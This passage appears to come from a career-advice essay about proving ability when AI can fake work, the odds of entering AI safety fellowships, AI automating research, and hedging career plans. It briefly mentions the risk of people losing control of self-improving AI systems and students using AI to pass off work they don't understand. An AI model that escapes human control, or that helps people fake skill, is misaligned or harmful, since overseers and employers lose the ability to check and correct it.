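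These figures are for tests that an employer sets and scores in the same way for everyone. A project that a student chooses herself and builds at home with AI could easily predict less. Some evidence links a public record of work to higher pay. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) cites research on open-source software, which volunteers often write together in public. In that research, programmers who had earned a higher rank in a project had wages up to 18% higher. But good programmers would probably earn more anyway, and AI may now make such records easier to build.

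A project is most useful if it also gives an interviewer something to ask about. The student gets to talk about work she knows, and the interviewer can check how well she understands it.

### Whether degrees gain or lose value

The commenter who urged Kuperman to stay in college thought employers might rely more on degrees once AI had made work tests less useful. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (Qian and Yu, 2026) gives a theoretical argument for this. It models an employer who sees credentials and work history, and also asks for things an applicant can fake, such as cover letters and take-home tasks. Some people can fake these much more easily than others. As this difference grows, the employer finds it harder to tell whether good work reflects ability or ease of faking. The best hiring rule, taking into account the burden on applicants as well, then approaches using credentials and work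 history alone.

Qian and Yu would give people with strong records the job without extra tasks, but would still let some others qualify by doing a demanding one. This helps a few good people whose records understate their ability, but the share of jobs filled this way shrinks as people differ more in how well they can fake skill.

The argument assumes that, among people with the same credentials, skill at faking is unrelated to skill at the job. This is reasonable for surgeons, whose ability to polish a CV with AI has little to do with how well they operate. It is much less reasonable for analysts who will use AI all day, because an applicant who gets excellent work out of AI is demonstrating one of the skills the employer wants.

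Degrees also depend partly on work that students can now do with AI. Goutham and Gu (2026), in *From AI-Free Gates to AI-First Work*, interviewed 23 engineering and computing students and recent graduates in India, where many employers require a minimum grade average. Students used AI to do assignments, and to predict exam questions and memorise the answers, so even supervised exams didn't always test understanding. They tried harder to understand work they expected to explain in person. Most of them studied in one city, but many students elsewhere probably use AI in similar ways.

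Pal and Park (2026), in *Game theory of academic effort and hiring in the age of AI*, show how much depends on the test. In their model, young researchers either study a field deeply or use AI to write many papers they barely understand. Recruiters then give them a test, such as an interview, which everyone with a deep understanding passes and a share τ of the others fail. Suppose recruiters hire those who pass and reject those who fail. If the job is worth W and deep study costs δ more, studying deeply pays when

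W − δ ≥ (1 − τ) × W, or δ ≤ τ × W

If a job is worth $50,000 and a test catches 90% of people who lack understanding, real study is worth up to $45,000 of effort. If the test catches only half of them, the limit is $25,000. For study to pay off, employers also have to believe that some applicants have studied deeply. If employers attribute every pass to luck, they reject everyone, and no single student gains by learning more.

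Some academics already want to test understanding more directly. Pal and Park report that a summit of mathematicians recommended giving less weight to the text of a dissertation and more to the oral defence. A group in theoretical computer science proposed reviewing at most three works per applicant and having applicants explain technical ideas at a blackboard.

A degree may therefore carry more weight even as it becomes less informative, because cover letters and unsupervised tests have become less informative even faster. This is a good reason, besides the financial return, to finish a nearly complete degree. It is also a reason to choose courses with oral exams or supervised projects, and to let at least one teacher get to know one's work well. In 2025, an adviser in 80,000 Hours' *Ask a career advisor* told a computer science student to finish the degree with decent grades, but not to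 prioritise credentials for their own sake.

A hiring experiment, *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (2026), found that AI qualifications from short courses can partly make up for not having a bachelor's degree. They may lose this value if almost anyone can get one in a few weeks, because employers would soon learn little from them.

### How to build a convincing project

Demonstrable output, meaning finished work that others can inspect, has some advantages over another qualification. A student can produce it in weeks, she learns the work by doing it, and an employer can judge it without asking where she studied. One way to go about it is this:

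1. Choose one role and read several job advertisements for it.
2. Ask three or four people who do that job, or hire for it, what would convince them that a beginner was good at it.
3. Find someone with a small problem of that kind, and build the simplest thing that would help.
4. Publish it with a short account of what the user needed, which options you rejected, what AI did and how you checked it.
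5. Ask the user, and someone who does the job, what is wrong with it.
6. Fix the worst problem, or start a slightly harder project.

People often skip the second step because starting to build is more comfortable. But one conversation can save a student a month of work on something employers don't care about, and the person she talks to may remember her when a job comes up. It also helps to ask for criticism after a few days, while she can still change direction easily.

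Some work should stay private. A clinic or business may need to keep its data confidential, and people who want to work in government may do better to show a draft to a few experts than to publish every early opinion. In those cases, a private copy of the work and a reference can still show a person's ability.

Projects also go out of date. An app that impressed employers last year may now take one afternoon of prompting to build. The student should show recent work and explain the choices she made rather than how hard it was to build. If she mainly wants to contribute, she can build something for a person with an important problem, so that the work does some good even if no employer looks at it.

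### A weak project and a strong one

Suppose a second-year statistics student wants to become a data analyst in a hospital. A weak project would be to download public figures on waiting times and have AI build an interactive dashboard with forecasts. The dashboard takes a weekend and looks professional, but no hospital asked for it, and she can't explain why the forecast uses four weeks of data or how it handles public holidays.

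For her strong project, she goes to a local clinic where about one in six patients misses an appointment. The manager tells her that the receptionists have time to phone ten patients a day, and asks whom they should call. AI writes most of the code for a daily list, and the student runs it on the clinic's own computer so that patient records stay there. The first version fails because it puts the patients most likely to miss an appointment at the top, and the receptionists find that many of them have changed their phone numbers. She changes the list to favour people they can reach.

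She then tests it for six weeks, choosing at random which days the receptionists use the list. Patients miss 78 of 600 appointments on days with the list and 96 of 600 on the other days. She writes that the result looks promising, but that a difference this large would occur by chance about one time in seven. The clinic decides to keep using the list for another two months.

AI could have written the code for both projects, and probably the reports. But somebody had to get the clinic to try the list for six weeks, and had to talk to the receptionists to find out about the phone numbers. A weaker applicant with the same AI could have produced the first version, but she would have found it harder to notice why it failed, fix it and keep the clinic interested. Spence's model requires this kind of difference, where a signal is harder for weaker applicants to produce.

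The student could still have invented the whole story, so the manager's willingness to take a call from an employer is better evidence than another page of explanation. An interviewer can also ask what she would have done if the receptionists had refused to use the list. The project doesn't show that she can program without AI, so if the job requires that, she will also need to pass a supervised test.

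### How projects fail

Many projects fail because nobody needed them. AI has made this mistake easier to make, since a student can now build an app before asking whether anyone wants it. Friends will usually say they like it, so repeated use without a reminder, or a complaint when the app stops working, is better evidence.

Some students build too many projects. A dozen that AI could have made in an afternoon each mostly show that the student has access to AI, and an employer with ten minutes to spare may open the worst one. Choosing the best two is also a small test of judgement. The exception is an employer who wants volume. In Pal and Park's model, if recruiters value output enough to hire on it alone, nobody studies deeply and the test makes no difference. This is another reason to ask people in the job what they look for.

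Some students can't explain their own work. One person told Goutham and Gu about students who felt "some level of underconfidence" when they presented AI-made projects in job interviews, because the work wasn't entirely theirs. A student can check whether she understands her project by closing the AI, explaining each main decision to a friend and then changing one part herself. If she can't explain a part, she should learn it or remove it.

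The most serious problem is that unpaid work favours people who can afford to do it. Goutham and Gu cite Armstrong and Metaxa's survey of 448 computer science students in Philadelphia, in which only referrals and family income predicted job offers, while free practice for coding tests did not. The survey doesn't show why, but richer students have more time for projects and are more likely to know someone who runs a clinic. They can also pay for better AI. Some of the students in India found free tools good enough for coursework but not always for preparing for job interviews.

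Employers can make this worse because they don't pay for applicants' time. If a take-home task needs 20 hours and one applicant in 20 gets the job, applicants work a total of 400 hours for each person hired. Qian and Yu show that an employer who cares only about finding the best people may set tasks that require almost as much effort as the job is worth to applicants. Applicants can reasonably ask, before starting a long task, how many people are still being considered and whether the employer pays for the time.

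A student who has to earn money can often improve something at the job she already has. If she works in a café that throws away too much food, she could record what is left each evening and suggest smaller orders. Her manager can confirm the result, and she gets paid while she collects the data. She could also ask a teacher to accept a project for a real organisation in place of an ordinary assignment. Employers could help by offering short paid work trials, which are harder to fake than take-home tasks and are open to applicants without savings.

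## Whether to specialise in AI

The statistics student who built a call list for a clinic was using AI in healthcare. If she says she wants to "go into AI", she could mean continuing this work, joining a company that builds AI, or helping to make AI safe. People often discuss these as one decision, although they differ a lot in pay, competition and effect on the world.

Building AI is the obvious choice for someone who wants a high income soon. OpenAI's annualised revenue grew from $13 billion to more than $40 billion in the year to August, and Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, according to *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). Companies growing this fast can pay a lot to people they want to hire, but they also have the best tools for doing the work they would otherwise give to beginners.

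Using AI in another field is a much smaller commitment than specialising in AI. A nurse or an economist who learns to use AI well can stay in nursing or economics, and still has a profession if AI progress stalls.

The harder decision is whether to go into AI safety or AI governance (the laws, standards and company rules that control how people build and use AI). The main reason to do so is to contribute, since other work often pays better and is easier to get.

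### The case for going in now

In his 80,000 Hours interview, Todd ranked two problems highest: people losing control of AI systems, and a few people using AI to gain extreme power. If either is a real possibility in the next decade, even a small reduction in the risk could do more good than most careers do. Early work may also achieve more than later work. But this argument holds only if an extra person can reduce the risk.

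A newcomer's chances of doing so are better than in most sciences because so much of the field is new. Todd mentioned questions such as what legal status to give an AI that might be sentient, how to govern space, and how to stop people gradually losing influence as AI takes over running society. Hardly anyone has worked on these for ten years. A year has often been enough to reach the frontier in AI policy, whereas a physics student may need most of a decade.

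Todd also thinks people take too narrow a view of who can help. Besides technical researchers, he wants lawyers, historians, economists, and engineers who can work on pandemic protection. His example is Jess Whittlestone, who studied philosophy at Oxford and was most interested in the philosophy of mind. She couldn't see how to do much good as a philosopher, so she tried evidence-based policy, moved into AI ethics, and eventually ran the AI policy team at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. She now finds the subject fascinating. This is one success story chosen by an advocate, but it shows that interest can develop after someone starts the work.

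People who get onto a good training programme usually stay in the field. Constellation, which runs the Astra fellowship, reports that over 80% of Astra's first cohort now work full-time in AI safety. MATS, a research fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced mentors, reports 80% for people who took part before 2025. These programmes pick people who would have had good prospects anyway, and their earlier fellows faced less competition for jobs. The figures are better evidence of the value of a place than of an applicant's chance of getting one.

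### Todd's three-month route

Todd says it is possible, though not easy, to move into AI safety within months. He described a standard way of doing it:

1. Take a crash course in the main problems, the disagreements about timelines and who works on what. Todd suggests a short reading list, followed by a course from BlueDot, an organisation that teaches AI safety.
2. Choose a broad type of work, such as operations, communications, policy or technical research, and find organisations that do it.
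3. Talk to as many people there as possible. Ask how someone with your skills could help, and what you could do in three months to become a strong candidate for a particular job.
4. Apply for many jobs and fellowships.
5. Use any spare time to produce a piece of real work that you can show people.
6. Take the best offer, or change the plan if there isn't one.

Someone without an offer could spend the next year or two learning a useful skill in a startup, in government or in another cause. She could also help from her current job. Todd suggested donating, correcting common misconceptions about AI, and building political support for a pause in AI development.

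Other people in the field expect it to take longer. *How to be an AI safety research engineer* recommends allowing about a year for learning and job hunting, and estimates around a 30% chance of getting a job after a BlueDot course. Three months is more realistic for someone who already has a skill these organisations need and lacks only background in AI.

Todd says operations, communications and policy are all short of people. By operations he means work such as management, accounting, hiring and finding an office. The evidence supports him, but mostly for experienced people. The 38 AI safety leaders surveyed in 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) had most trouble finding good chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know about AI. Several said that one to three years of relevant experience plus a course or fellowship can be enough for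 jobs outside technical research. 80,000 Hours' career review *Scaling organisations making AI go well* says the posts that organisations struggle to fill are senior ones, such as chief operating officer and recruiting lead.

A new graduate has none of this experience. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Zurek, 2026), a review of published work on hiring in the field, reports anecdotal evidence that openings for generalists attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations. *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?* likewise suggests that the field may be short of senior professionals but not of motivated juniors. So Todd's claim is probably right about the organisations but too encouraging for a 21-year-old.

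Advice to specialise in AI can be too encouraging even for someone with a trade. *Experience of a generalist transitioning into AI safety* is by a freelance web designer who began the move in late 2025. The designer took courses, spoke to career advisers and redesigned websites for two AI safety organisations without pay, while living on commercial work. Everyone said the field needed such skills, but by June 2026 the designer had only some promising leads and no paid contract. A commenter who was trying to hire generalists doubted the usual advice to write in public, and thought applicants should show success at the job they want, which usually isn't writing.

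### How many people apply

The best current figures come from MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*, which covers its summer 2026 fellowship. MATS received 2,203 applications and made 126 offers, an offer rate of 5.7%. Applicants could choose more than one track, so some are counted in more than one row below.

| Track | Applied | Offers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical research | 1,683 | 107 | 6.4% |
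| Technical governance | 373 | 20 | 5.4% |
| Theory | 687 | 36 | 5.2% |
| Policy and strategy | 445 | 17 | 3.8% |
| Compute infrastructure | 277 | 6 | 2.2% |

Policy was harder to get into at MATS than empirical research, which is evidence against a severe shortage of policy people at every level. But the policy applicants may have been weaker, and MATS may have had fewer mentors for them.

Other fellowships are at least as selective. Pivotal's research fellowship typically accepts around 3% of applicants, and Zurek found that many programmes accept less than that. Part-time programmes can be easier to get into. SPAR, where beginners do research projects with a mentor, accepts about 18%, according to one applicant (yeedrag, 2025, *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*).

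Fellows still face competition for jobs. Zurek expects technical fellowships to produce 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* covers three years of AI safety and security posts on the 80,000 Hours job board, or about 1,200 a year. That is roughly two new fellows for each advertised post, and many posts require experience that fellows don't have. The true ratio is probably lower, since hiring has grown, some jobs never reach the board, and some fellows go on to doctorates or start organisations.

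Many applicants find it strange that a field whose members call it urgent and neglected rejects so many people. Nick (2026), in *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, complained that each advertised job seemed to attract hundreds of people with excellent credentials. Conor Barnes, who manages the job board, answered that many of them still don't fit the role, and that an organisation may need more people but lack the managers to absorb them. Nick replied that employers who really are in a hurry train people who aren't perfect, as technology companies did when they hired aggressively during the pandemic.

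John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, and his findings support Barnes on the facts. He found that the shortage of senior researchers limits everything else. Each can supervise only a few juniors, so organisations look for people who need hardly any supervision. They put most weight on a recommendation from someone they trust who has worked with the applicant. Money can't produce experienced supervisors quickly, which is a fair answer to Nick's comparison with technology companies. But the field may need more people and still have no place for a particular applicant.

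The main objection to all these figures is that an acceptance rate is an average, which may not match any applicant's actual chance. Suppose a programme has 2,000 applicants, of whom 200 have a 50% chance and the rest have none. Its acceptance rate is 5%, though nobody has a 5% chance. It would be a serious mistake for a strong applicant to be put off by that average, or for a weak one to think it gives her a small chance of getting in. Applying early is a fairly easy way for a student to find out which group she is in.

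The number of training places has grown along with demand. Pivotal went from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025, and one of its staff guessed that acceptance rates across the field had stayed roughly constant for two years. MATS now runs three cohorts a year and has added tracks in biosecurity and in founding organisations.

### AI research is automating itself

A student who wins one of these places may find that AI can soon do the work. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work. The exact percentage therefore doesn't mean much, but a rise that large in six months is hard to dismiss.

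The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a test of judgement about what to try next, which was expected to be among the last skills AI would take over. Claude had to choose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. It matched the human researchers' judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026.

AI can do research tasks without speeding up the whole research process to the same degree, because experiments still need chips and time, and someone has to decide whether to believe the results. In August Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In October METR estimated that the overall speed-up was about twofold, with most of it due to AI.

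Beginners are likely to be affected first. Teichman's interviewees expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years. They said experienced engineers notice when AI has written badly designed code, while juniors often accept it and somebody has to rewrite it later. A first-year student who spends four years preparing to run experiments for a senior researcher would start looking for work in 2030, near the end of that period.

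Todd replies, as he does for other jobs, that the parts AI can't yet do become bottlenecks and gain value. The interviews partly support this. Most of the technical organisations expected to need more people who can start a new line of research, and demand was already growing for people who manage projects or explain results to governments. A 22-year-old may find it hard to do any of these well, though someone who starts now will have more practice by the time it matters.

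Automation still threatens an AI researcher's livelihood more than her contribution, because research she finishes before AI takes over the work can remain useful. But she will have to find another job, and automation will probably also be reducing the number of jobs in programming, her most natural alternative.

### Personal fit and other causes

A person can also do more good in a less important field if she is much better at the work. If a given amount of good work does three times as much for the world in AI safety as in pandemic prevention, a student who would get five times as much done in pandemic prevention would do more good there. Differences this large are believable, because someone who dislikes her work and never gets past junior posts may achieve very little.

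Students are poor judges of their fit for work they haven't tried. Many would have advised Whittlestone to stay in philosophy. A student would learn more from a few weekends repeating a published experiment or summarising a draft law for a local politician than from asking herself whether she is "an AI person". She should also count evidence she already has, since three years of good laboratory work is much stronger evidence of fit than an exciting weekend of reading about superintelligence.

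Pandemic prevention is probably the easiest alternative to defend. Todd said it mainly requires people who can build companies and do engineering, and that much of the work would be worth doing even without AI. Faster technological progress could make engineered pandemics more likely, so prevention would also help if transformative AI arrives soon. The benefits of global health work often come early and don't depend on a forecast. A child who avoids malaria in 2027 is better off whether transformative AI arrives in 2032 or 2060. If progress stalls for decades, someone who stayed in global health will have had a whole career of useful work, without the risk of having to start again after preparing for 2030.

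People who favour specialising in AI reply that it will affect these fields anyway. Todd thinks anyone in global health should be considering how AI could help. That is sensible, but it is a reason to use AI within a field rather than to leave the field. An epidemiologist who learns to detect outbreaks with AI can keep working with her colleagues and using her knowledge of disease.

She can also give money. Todd's example is METR, which told him it wanted to do about 30 projects but had enough staff for only one or two in the next quarter. Its technical staff could earn far more at AI companies, so donations help METR hire and keep them. Todd finds it odd that many people who call AI the most pressing problem donate to malaria charities. They may be unsure about AI, in which case splitting their work and money between causes is reasonable.

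### When everything depends on one forecast

People who move into AI safety often change more than their job. They may also move to San Francisco or London, make friends who share their forecast of when transformative AI will arrive, and stop saving for a retirement they don't expect to have. If the forecast is wrong, they can lose their job, their friends and their life in that city at the same time, and have less in savings.

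Suppose a woman has a 20% chance of losing each of three things: her job, her savings and her circle of friends. If the risks are independent, she has less than a 1% chance of losing all three. That chance rises to 20%, 25 times as high, if all three depend on the same forecast. Her average loss is the same in both cases.

Changing employer within the field gives less protection than it seems. Zurek thinks Coefficient Giving probably supplies well over half of the philanthropic money for AI safety, so a change in its priorities could affect many organisations at once. She expected a stock market listing of Anthropic to bring in much more money. That would reduce the dependence on one funder but make more salaries depend on how well an AI company does.

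This is a good reason to keep ordinary savings and some friends who aren't interested in AI. It is a weaker reason to refuse a job, since most jobs depend heavily on one industry. The people most at risk are those who have borrowed money or given up a secure profession to enter the field. If their friends all hold the same view, they may also find it harder to notice that the evidence has changed.

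### Jobs that may add to the danger

An engineer who fears powerful AI and wants to slow its development could end up speeding it up by taking a job making models better at AI research. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that Anthropic itself has warned that small faults in self-improving AI could compound until people lose control, and has said the world should have the option to slow or pause development.

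People who take jobs building AI often answer that one more engineer makes little difference. If ten times as many people build AI as work on making it safe, and each group's output depends on its size, then a year spent building AI does about a tenth as much harm as a year of safety work does good. The engineer also learns skills she can later use in safety work. This argument is reasonably good for someone who builds scheduling software for hospitals, but poor for a talented researcher at a leading company, who may speed up progress far more than the average engineer. She may also come to share her colleagues' views and never move to safety work.

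Avoiding AI companies altogether has a drawback too. Teichman notes that people can only learn at these companies how to make a safety measure work in a product that millions use without making the model worse at everything else. Safety teams there do work that nobody else can. But making a model more reliable also makes it easier to sell, and the profits pay for the next model.

An applicant can partly judge whether a job would help by asking what her own team would produce and who would use it. The job probably helps if the team would produce a test that could delay the release of a dangerous model. If the team would produce a faster way to train the next model, the word "safety" in the job title shouldn't reassure her much.

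### What a small chance is worth

Suppose a student can spend a year applying for AI posts, with a 5% chance of getting one, or a year applying for other useful posts, with a 50% chance. Let A and B be how much better each post would be for her, or for the world, than getting neither. Applying for AI is the better choice if

0.05 × A > 0.5 × B

so the AI post has to be worth more than ten times as much as the other. The 5% is invented, but it is close to the rate at which MATS makes offers. Few students could say with confidence that one job is ten times better than another.

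The answer changes a lot if we relax the assumptions:

| Situation | Calculation | AI post must be worth |
|---|---|---|
| One year, one kind of post | 0.5 / 0.05 | 10 times as much |
| She applies for both, and her chance of the other post drops to 40% | (0.5 − 0.95 × 0.4) / 0.05 | 2.4 times |
| She tries one kind for up to three years, with the same odds each year | 0.875 / 0.143 | 6.1 times |
| The same, but only one applicant in ten can ever get an AI post | 0.875 / 0.0875 | 10 times |
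| The same as the third row, but her AI odds rise to 12% after the first year | 0.875 / 0.264 | 3.3 times |
| One year, and trying for AI teaches her extra skills worth 0.3 × B | (0.5 − 0.3) / 0.05 | 4 times |

Applying for both makes the biggest difference, and most students can do it. The AI applications then take only the hours she would otherwise have spent on the other applications, rather than a whole year.

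Repeated attempts help less than the third row suggests. If one applicant in ten has a 50% chance each year and the rest have none, a rejection is evidence that she is one of those with no chance. Her chance in the second year is then about 2.6% instead of 5%. The three-year rows also leave out how many years she would have left to work in the post. She would usually get the other post sooner, which matters a lot if transformative AI may arrive in five years.

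Applicants can improve, though. In MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, mentors put 15.2% of returning applicants on their ranked lists, compared with 6.2% of first-timers, which is why the table uses a rise from 5% to 12%. MATS says most of the gap comes from the early stages of selection, but among people who reached the final stage, the figures were 25.9% and 14.6%, so mentors evidently saw a difference too. Some of the gap must come from weak applicants not trying again, so the 3.3 in the table is optimistic for someone who resubmits the same application a year later.

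The value of the skills depends on what the student does between applications. Filling in forms teaches very little, but work tests teach more, and some organisations pay for them. *Update from comfort zone to frontiers of impact* describes a career changer who applied for 27 jobs in the first four months of 2025 and earned $1,510 for 27 hours of work tests. The whole search included 50 rejections, which not everyone could bear.

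#### The cost of one application

For a single application, Pivotal's *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?* offers a simple formula. Let p be the chance of acceptance, F the stipend and expenses, I the value of contacts, learning and impact, and J what the applicant would otherwise earn. V is what she learns from the result, and C is the cost of her time. The application is worth

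p × (F + I − J) + V − C

In one of Pivotal's hypothetical examples, an undergraduate has a 2% chance of being accepted. She values the stipend and expenses at £7,500 and the other benefits at £8,000, would otherwise earn £3,000, and spends four hours applying, at £20 an hour. Counting £10 for the information she gains, the application is worth about £180. In another example, a professional has a 10% chance but would give up £16,000 in pay if accepted, and loses about £20 on average by applying.

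Application time matters more than it appears to. Yeedrag spent 22 hours on one MATS application, including 13 on the parts for individual mentors. If the undergraduate needed that long and nothing else changed, her £180 gain would become a £180 loss. A commenter on Pivotal's post added that a job seeker gives up time for other applications, which may have better odds, rather than leisure. They also pointed out that programmes with thousands of applicants rarely give feedback, and that a long run of rejections is demoralising. Pivotal thinks applicants can include most of this in the value they put on their time. That seems right in principle, though few people would think to do it.

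#### If someone else would take the job

When A and B measure contribution, they should also account for what would happen if the student turned the job down. Suppose the next person in line for the AI post would do it 90% as well as the student, and the next person for the other post would do it half as well. The student then adds only 10% of what the AI post achieves, but 50% of what the other achieves. To justify the original gamble, the AI post would have to achieve 50 times as much as the other. If nobody else could fill the AI post, and the other post's replacement stayed the same, five times as much would be enough.

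Some successful applicants seem easy to replace and others hard. A commenter on Nick's post thought that if only a tenth as many people applied, the best of them would be hardly any worse, which suggests that many successful applicants are easy to replace. Zurek's account of generalist jobs suggests the reverse, since employers there reject almost everyone. Research fellowships are probably closer to the first case and senior operations jobs to the second. The runner-up also goes on to do something else, so the student adds somewhat more than the difference between their work in the job. Her salary is the same however good the runner-up was.

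### Signs to look for

A student has good reason to specialise in AI safety or governance if several of these are true:

- Someone who does the work has seen hers and wants more of it. An interview with a mentor, a place on a waiting list or a request to use her project all count.
- She has an unusual combination that employers find scarce, such as Mandarin and AI policy, or experience of running a growing organisation.
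- She can support herself for about a year of trying, or can try while she studies or works.
- What she learns would still be useful if AI progress turned out to be slow.
- She keeps returning to a particular problem in the field when nobody has asked her to.

A person should probably not specialise in AI if she already does valuable work well and would have to start again as a beginner, if she needs a reliable income within months, or if her only offers come from teams that she thinks make AI more dangerous. It is also a bad sign if her main reason for specialising is that all her friends are applying.

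*How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* points out that many programmes send the same rejection email to someone who nearly got in and to someone with little chance. The stage an applicant reached is often more informative. At MATS, 90% of applicants passed the first screen, so failing it more than once is a strong warning sign. The next stage removed about 60% of those who were left, so failing there is a much weaker sign. People who reached the final stage did better than almost two thirds of all applicants, and have good reason to try again or apply to a similar programme.

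Many students will see mixed signs. The biology student who wants to prevent pandemics might reach the last round for a biosecurity fellowship and also get an offer from a public health laboratory. She could take the laboratory job, learn to use AI there, and apply for the fellowship again when it next opens. If she never gets in, she will still have spent the time learning how to stop outbreaks.

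## Keeping a plan reversible

A biology student who takes a laboratory job while still applying for a biosecurity fellowship keeps both careers open. This has option value, the value of being able to choose again after learning something new. However, she may progress more slowly in both careers than someone who has picked one.

According to the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, delaying a decision is worthwhile only if people are uncertain, one of the choices is hard to undo, and they will learn something by waiting. Its example is a forest that somebody wants to turn into farmland. If the forest might hold valuable genetic information, the owner can keep it for now, find out, and still farm the land later. But if nobody will learn anything about the forest in the meantime, the owner gains nothing by waiting.

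### What flexibility is worth

Suppose plan A pays 10 if transformative AI comes soon and 2 if it doesn't, while plan B pays 3 and 8. A flexible plan pays 6 either way. If p is the chance that AI comes soon, the average payoffs are

A = 2 + 8p, B = 8 − 5p, flexible = 6

The flexible plan is best only if p is between 40% and 50%, and even then it is ahead by at most about 0.3.

Now suppose that after a year the student finds out whether AI is coming soon and switches to the right plan, losing one point for the delay. The flexible plan then scores 9 if AI comes soon and 7 if it doesn't, and it is the best choice when p is between about 14% and 83%. The table adds two cases in which she learns less.

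| What she learns in a year | Pays if AI comes soon | Pays if not | Best if p is between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 6 | 40% and 50% |
| Which world she is in | 9 | 7 | 14% and 83% |
| News that is right four times out of five | 7.6 | 5.8 | 32% and 61% |
| Only that AI didn't come soon | 6 | 7 | 25% and 56% |

In the third row she always acts on the news, so one time in five she switches to the wrong plan. The fourth row shows a real danger, because the clearest sign of AI may come only once it has arrived, when she can no longer switch.

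Forecasts of AI changed a lot in 2026 but settled little, so the news a student gets about AI will probably be unreliable. She can learn about her own abilities more quickly. In *An Empirical Investigation of the Option Value of College Enrollment*, Stange used the college records of American men to estimate the value of deciding each year whether to continue, rather than committing before enrolling. For the average high school graduate, this option was worth $14,900 in 1992 dollars, or 14% of the total value of the opportunity to attend college. The share was 32% for those closest to undecided about enrolling. About 60% of the option's value came from what students learned in their first year.

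These figures come from a model of how students decide, so their accuracy depends on its assumptions, but they are still a good reason to test a career early. In a model by Yang (2025), the total value of college to people fell by a quarter if they couldn't start late or return after a break, which is another reason to prefer a leave of absence to dropping out.

### Plans A, B and Z

*Making your plan and putting it into action*, by 80,000 Hours, recommends a method from a book by Reid Hoffman, a founder of LinkedIn. Plan A is the route you would most like to take, plan B is a nearby alternative, and plan Z is a temporary way to pay the bills if both fail. Plan Z could be moving back in with your parents or returning to an old job. If you couldn't accept your plan Z, 80,000 Hours recommends changing plan A until you have a better safety net.

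The guide's example is Megan Cansfield, who was studying in Beijing and wanted to advise on international agreements about AI. Her plan A was to work her way up in the US government, ideally through a think tank. Plan B was consulting on Asia or another public-sector job, and plan Z was a return to corporate investigations, which tend to do well in recessions. She then got an advertised job analysing Chinese social media at the US embassy, and by 2025 she had a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI. Neither position was in her plan, but the plan helped her recognise that the embassy job led in the right direction.

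A plan Z that may survive a recession, such as corporate investigations, could still be vulnerable to AI because much of the work is research on a computer. A programmer whose plan B is data analysis and whose plan Z is freelance web design has three plans that AI could ruin in the same year. At least one of them should depend on something other than computer work, such as physical work, a licence or a family business.

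80,000 Hours' *Planning to adapt* suggests asking why plan A is most likely to fail and what you would do then. For the biology student, the most likely failure is that the fellowship keeps rejecting her. Her plan B could be to specialise in outbreak detection at the laboratory, and her plan Z to train as a hospital technician while living at home. The page also advises being careful about leaving paths that are hard to re-enter. For example, someone who might still want to be an academic should usually stay in academia for now.

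Small experiments can show whether to keep plan A. For example, a would-be researcher can find out fairly quickly how realistic the career is by applying to graduate school. The adviser on AI policy careers recommends running many small experiments and repeating some that failed, because an idea that people ignored in March might interest them in August. An experiment is most useful if the student decides beforehand what result would change her mind. A weekend of biosecurity reading has no option value if she would apply for the fellowship whatever happened.

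### Review dates and warning signs

80,000 Hours suggests reviewing a career plan every 6 to 24 months, or whenever important information is due. An academic might plan to reconsider her career if she hasn't published a certain number of papers by a certain date. At each review, she should mainly ask what she has learned since the last one, and if it's nothing significant, she can probably carry on.

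Six months is a sensible interval between reviews for someone whose plan depends on AI. A written list of the events that would change her planning horizon helps her avoid reconsidering her degree after every product launch. The first four signs below come from an early 2026 essay on career planning. The last, about livelihood, is invented, and the responses are suggestions.

| Sign | Planning horizon | Possible response |
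|---|---|---|
| AI finishes a software project lasting several weeks in unfamiliar code, and people correct fewer than 5% of its steps | Shorter | Prefer work that starts within a year |
| AI gets good at strategy and judgement without special training for each field | Shorter | Check whether plan B still makes sense |
| AI agents stop improving at real work for a year, at several companies | Longer | Reconsider longer courses |
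| Much more computing power brings only small improvements | Longer | Reconsider longer courses |
| Half as many graduates of her course find work in the field as two years ago | Shorter for livelihood | Start applying for plan B jobs |

The first sign looks closer now than when the essay came out. The second would be more informative for most students, because rapid AI progress in running a clinic or negotiating a contract would threaten many more careers than further progress in mathematics and coding.

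A student shouldn't change plans every time her forecast changes, because switching takes time and money. In the example, plan A beats plan B once the chance of AI coming soon is above 46%. But if switching loses her two points, she should move from B to A only if the chance rises above about 62%, and from A to B only if it falls below about 31%. Between those figures she should keep her current plan, so two students with the same forecast can be right to follow different plans.

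People may also overestimate what they would lose by switching. 80,000 Hours meets 21-year-olds who feel they must stay with a problem because their major was related to it, and points out that two years is little in a 40-year career. Two years is a third of a six-year planning horizon, but those years are gone whether or not the student switches, so the choice should depend only on what each plan offers from now on.

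### Saving, spending and borrowing

Savings make every other part of the plan easier to change. With six months' rent in the bank, a graduate can leave a bad job or turn down a poor offer. Another reason to save more, according to 80,000 Hours, is that people with savings would depend less on governments to share out the wealth that AI creates.

Some people who expect AI soon do the opposite. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity within ten years at over 50%. He hasn't paid into his retirement account for a decade, according to *Top AI Safety Researcher Says He's Stopped Saving for Retirement* (Wilkins, 2026). Elon Musk also thinks saving for retirement is irrelevant, but because he predicts that robots will make goods and services almost free (GOBankingRates, *Elon Musk Says You Don't Need To Worry About Saving for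 Retirement*). Soares runs an institute and still has the retirement account from his time at Google, so if he is wrong, he will be in a better financial position than a graduate with no savings who made the same choice.

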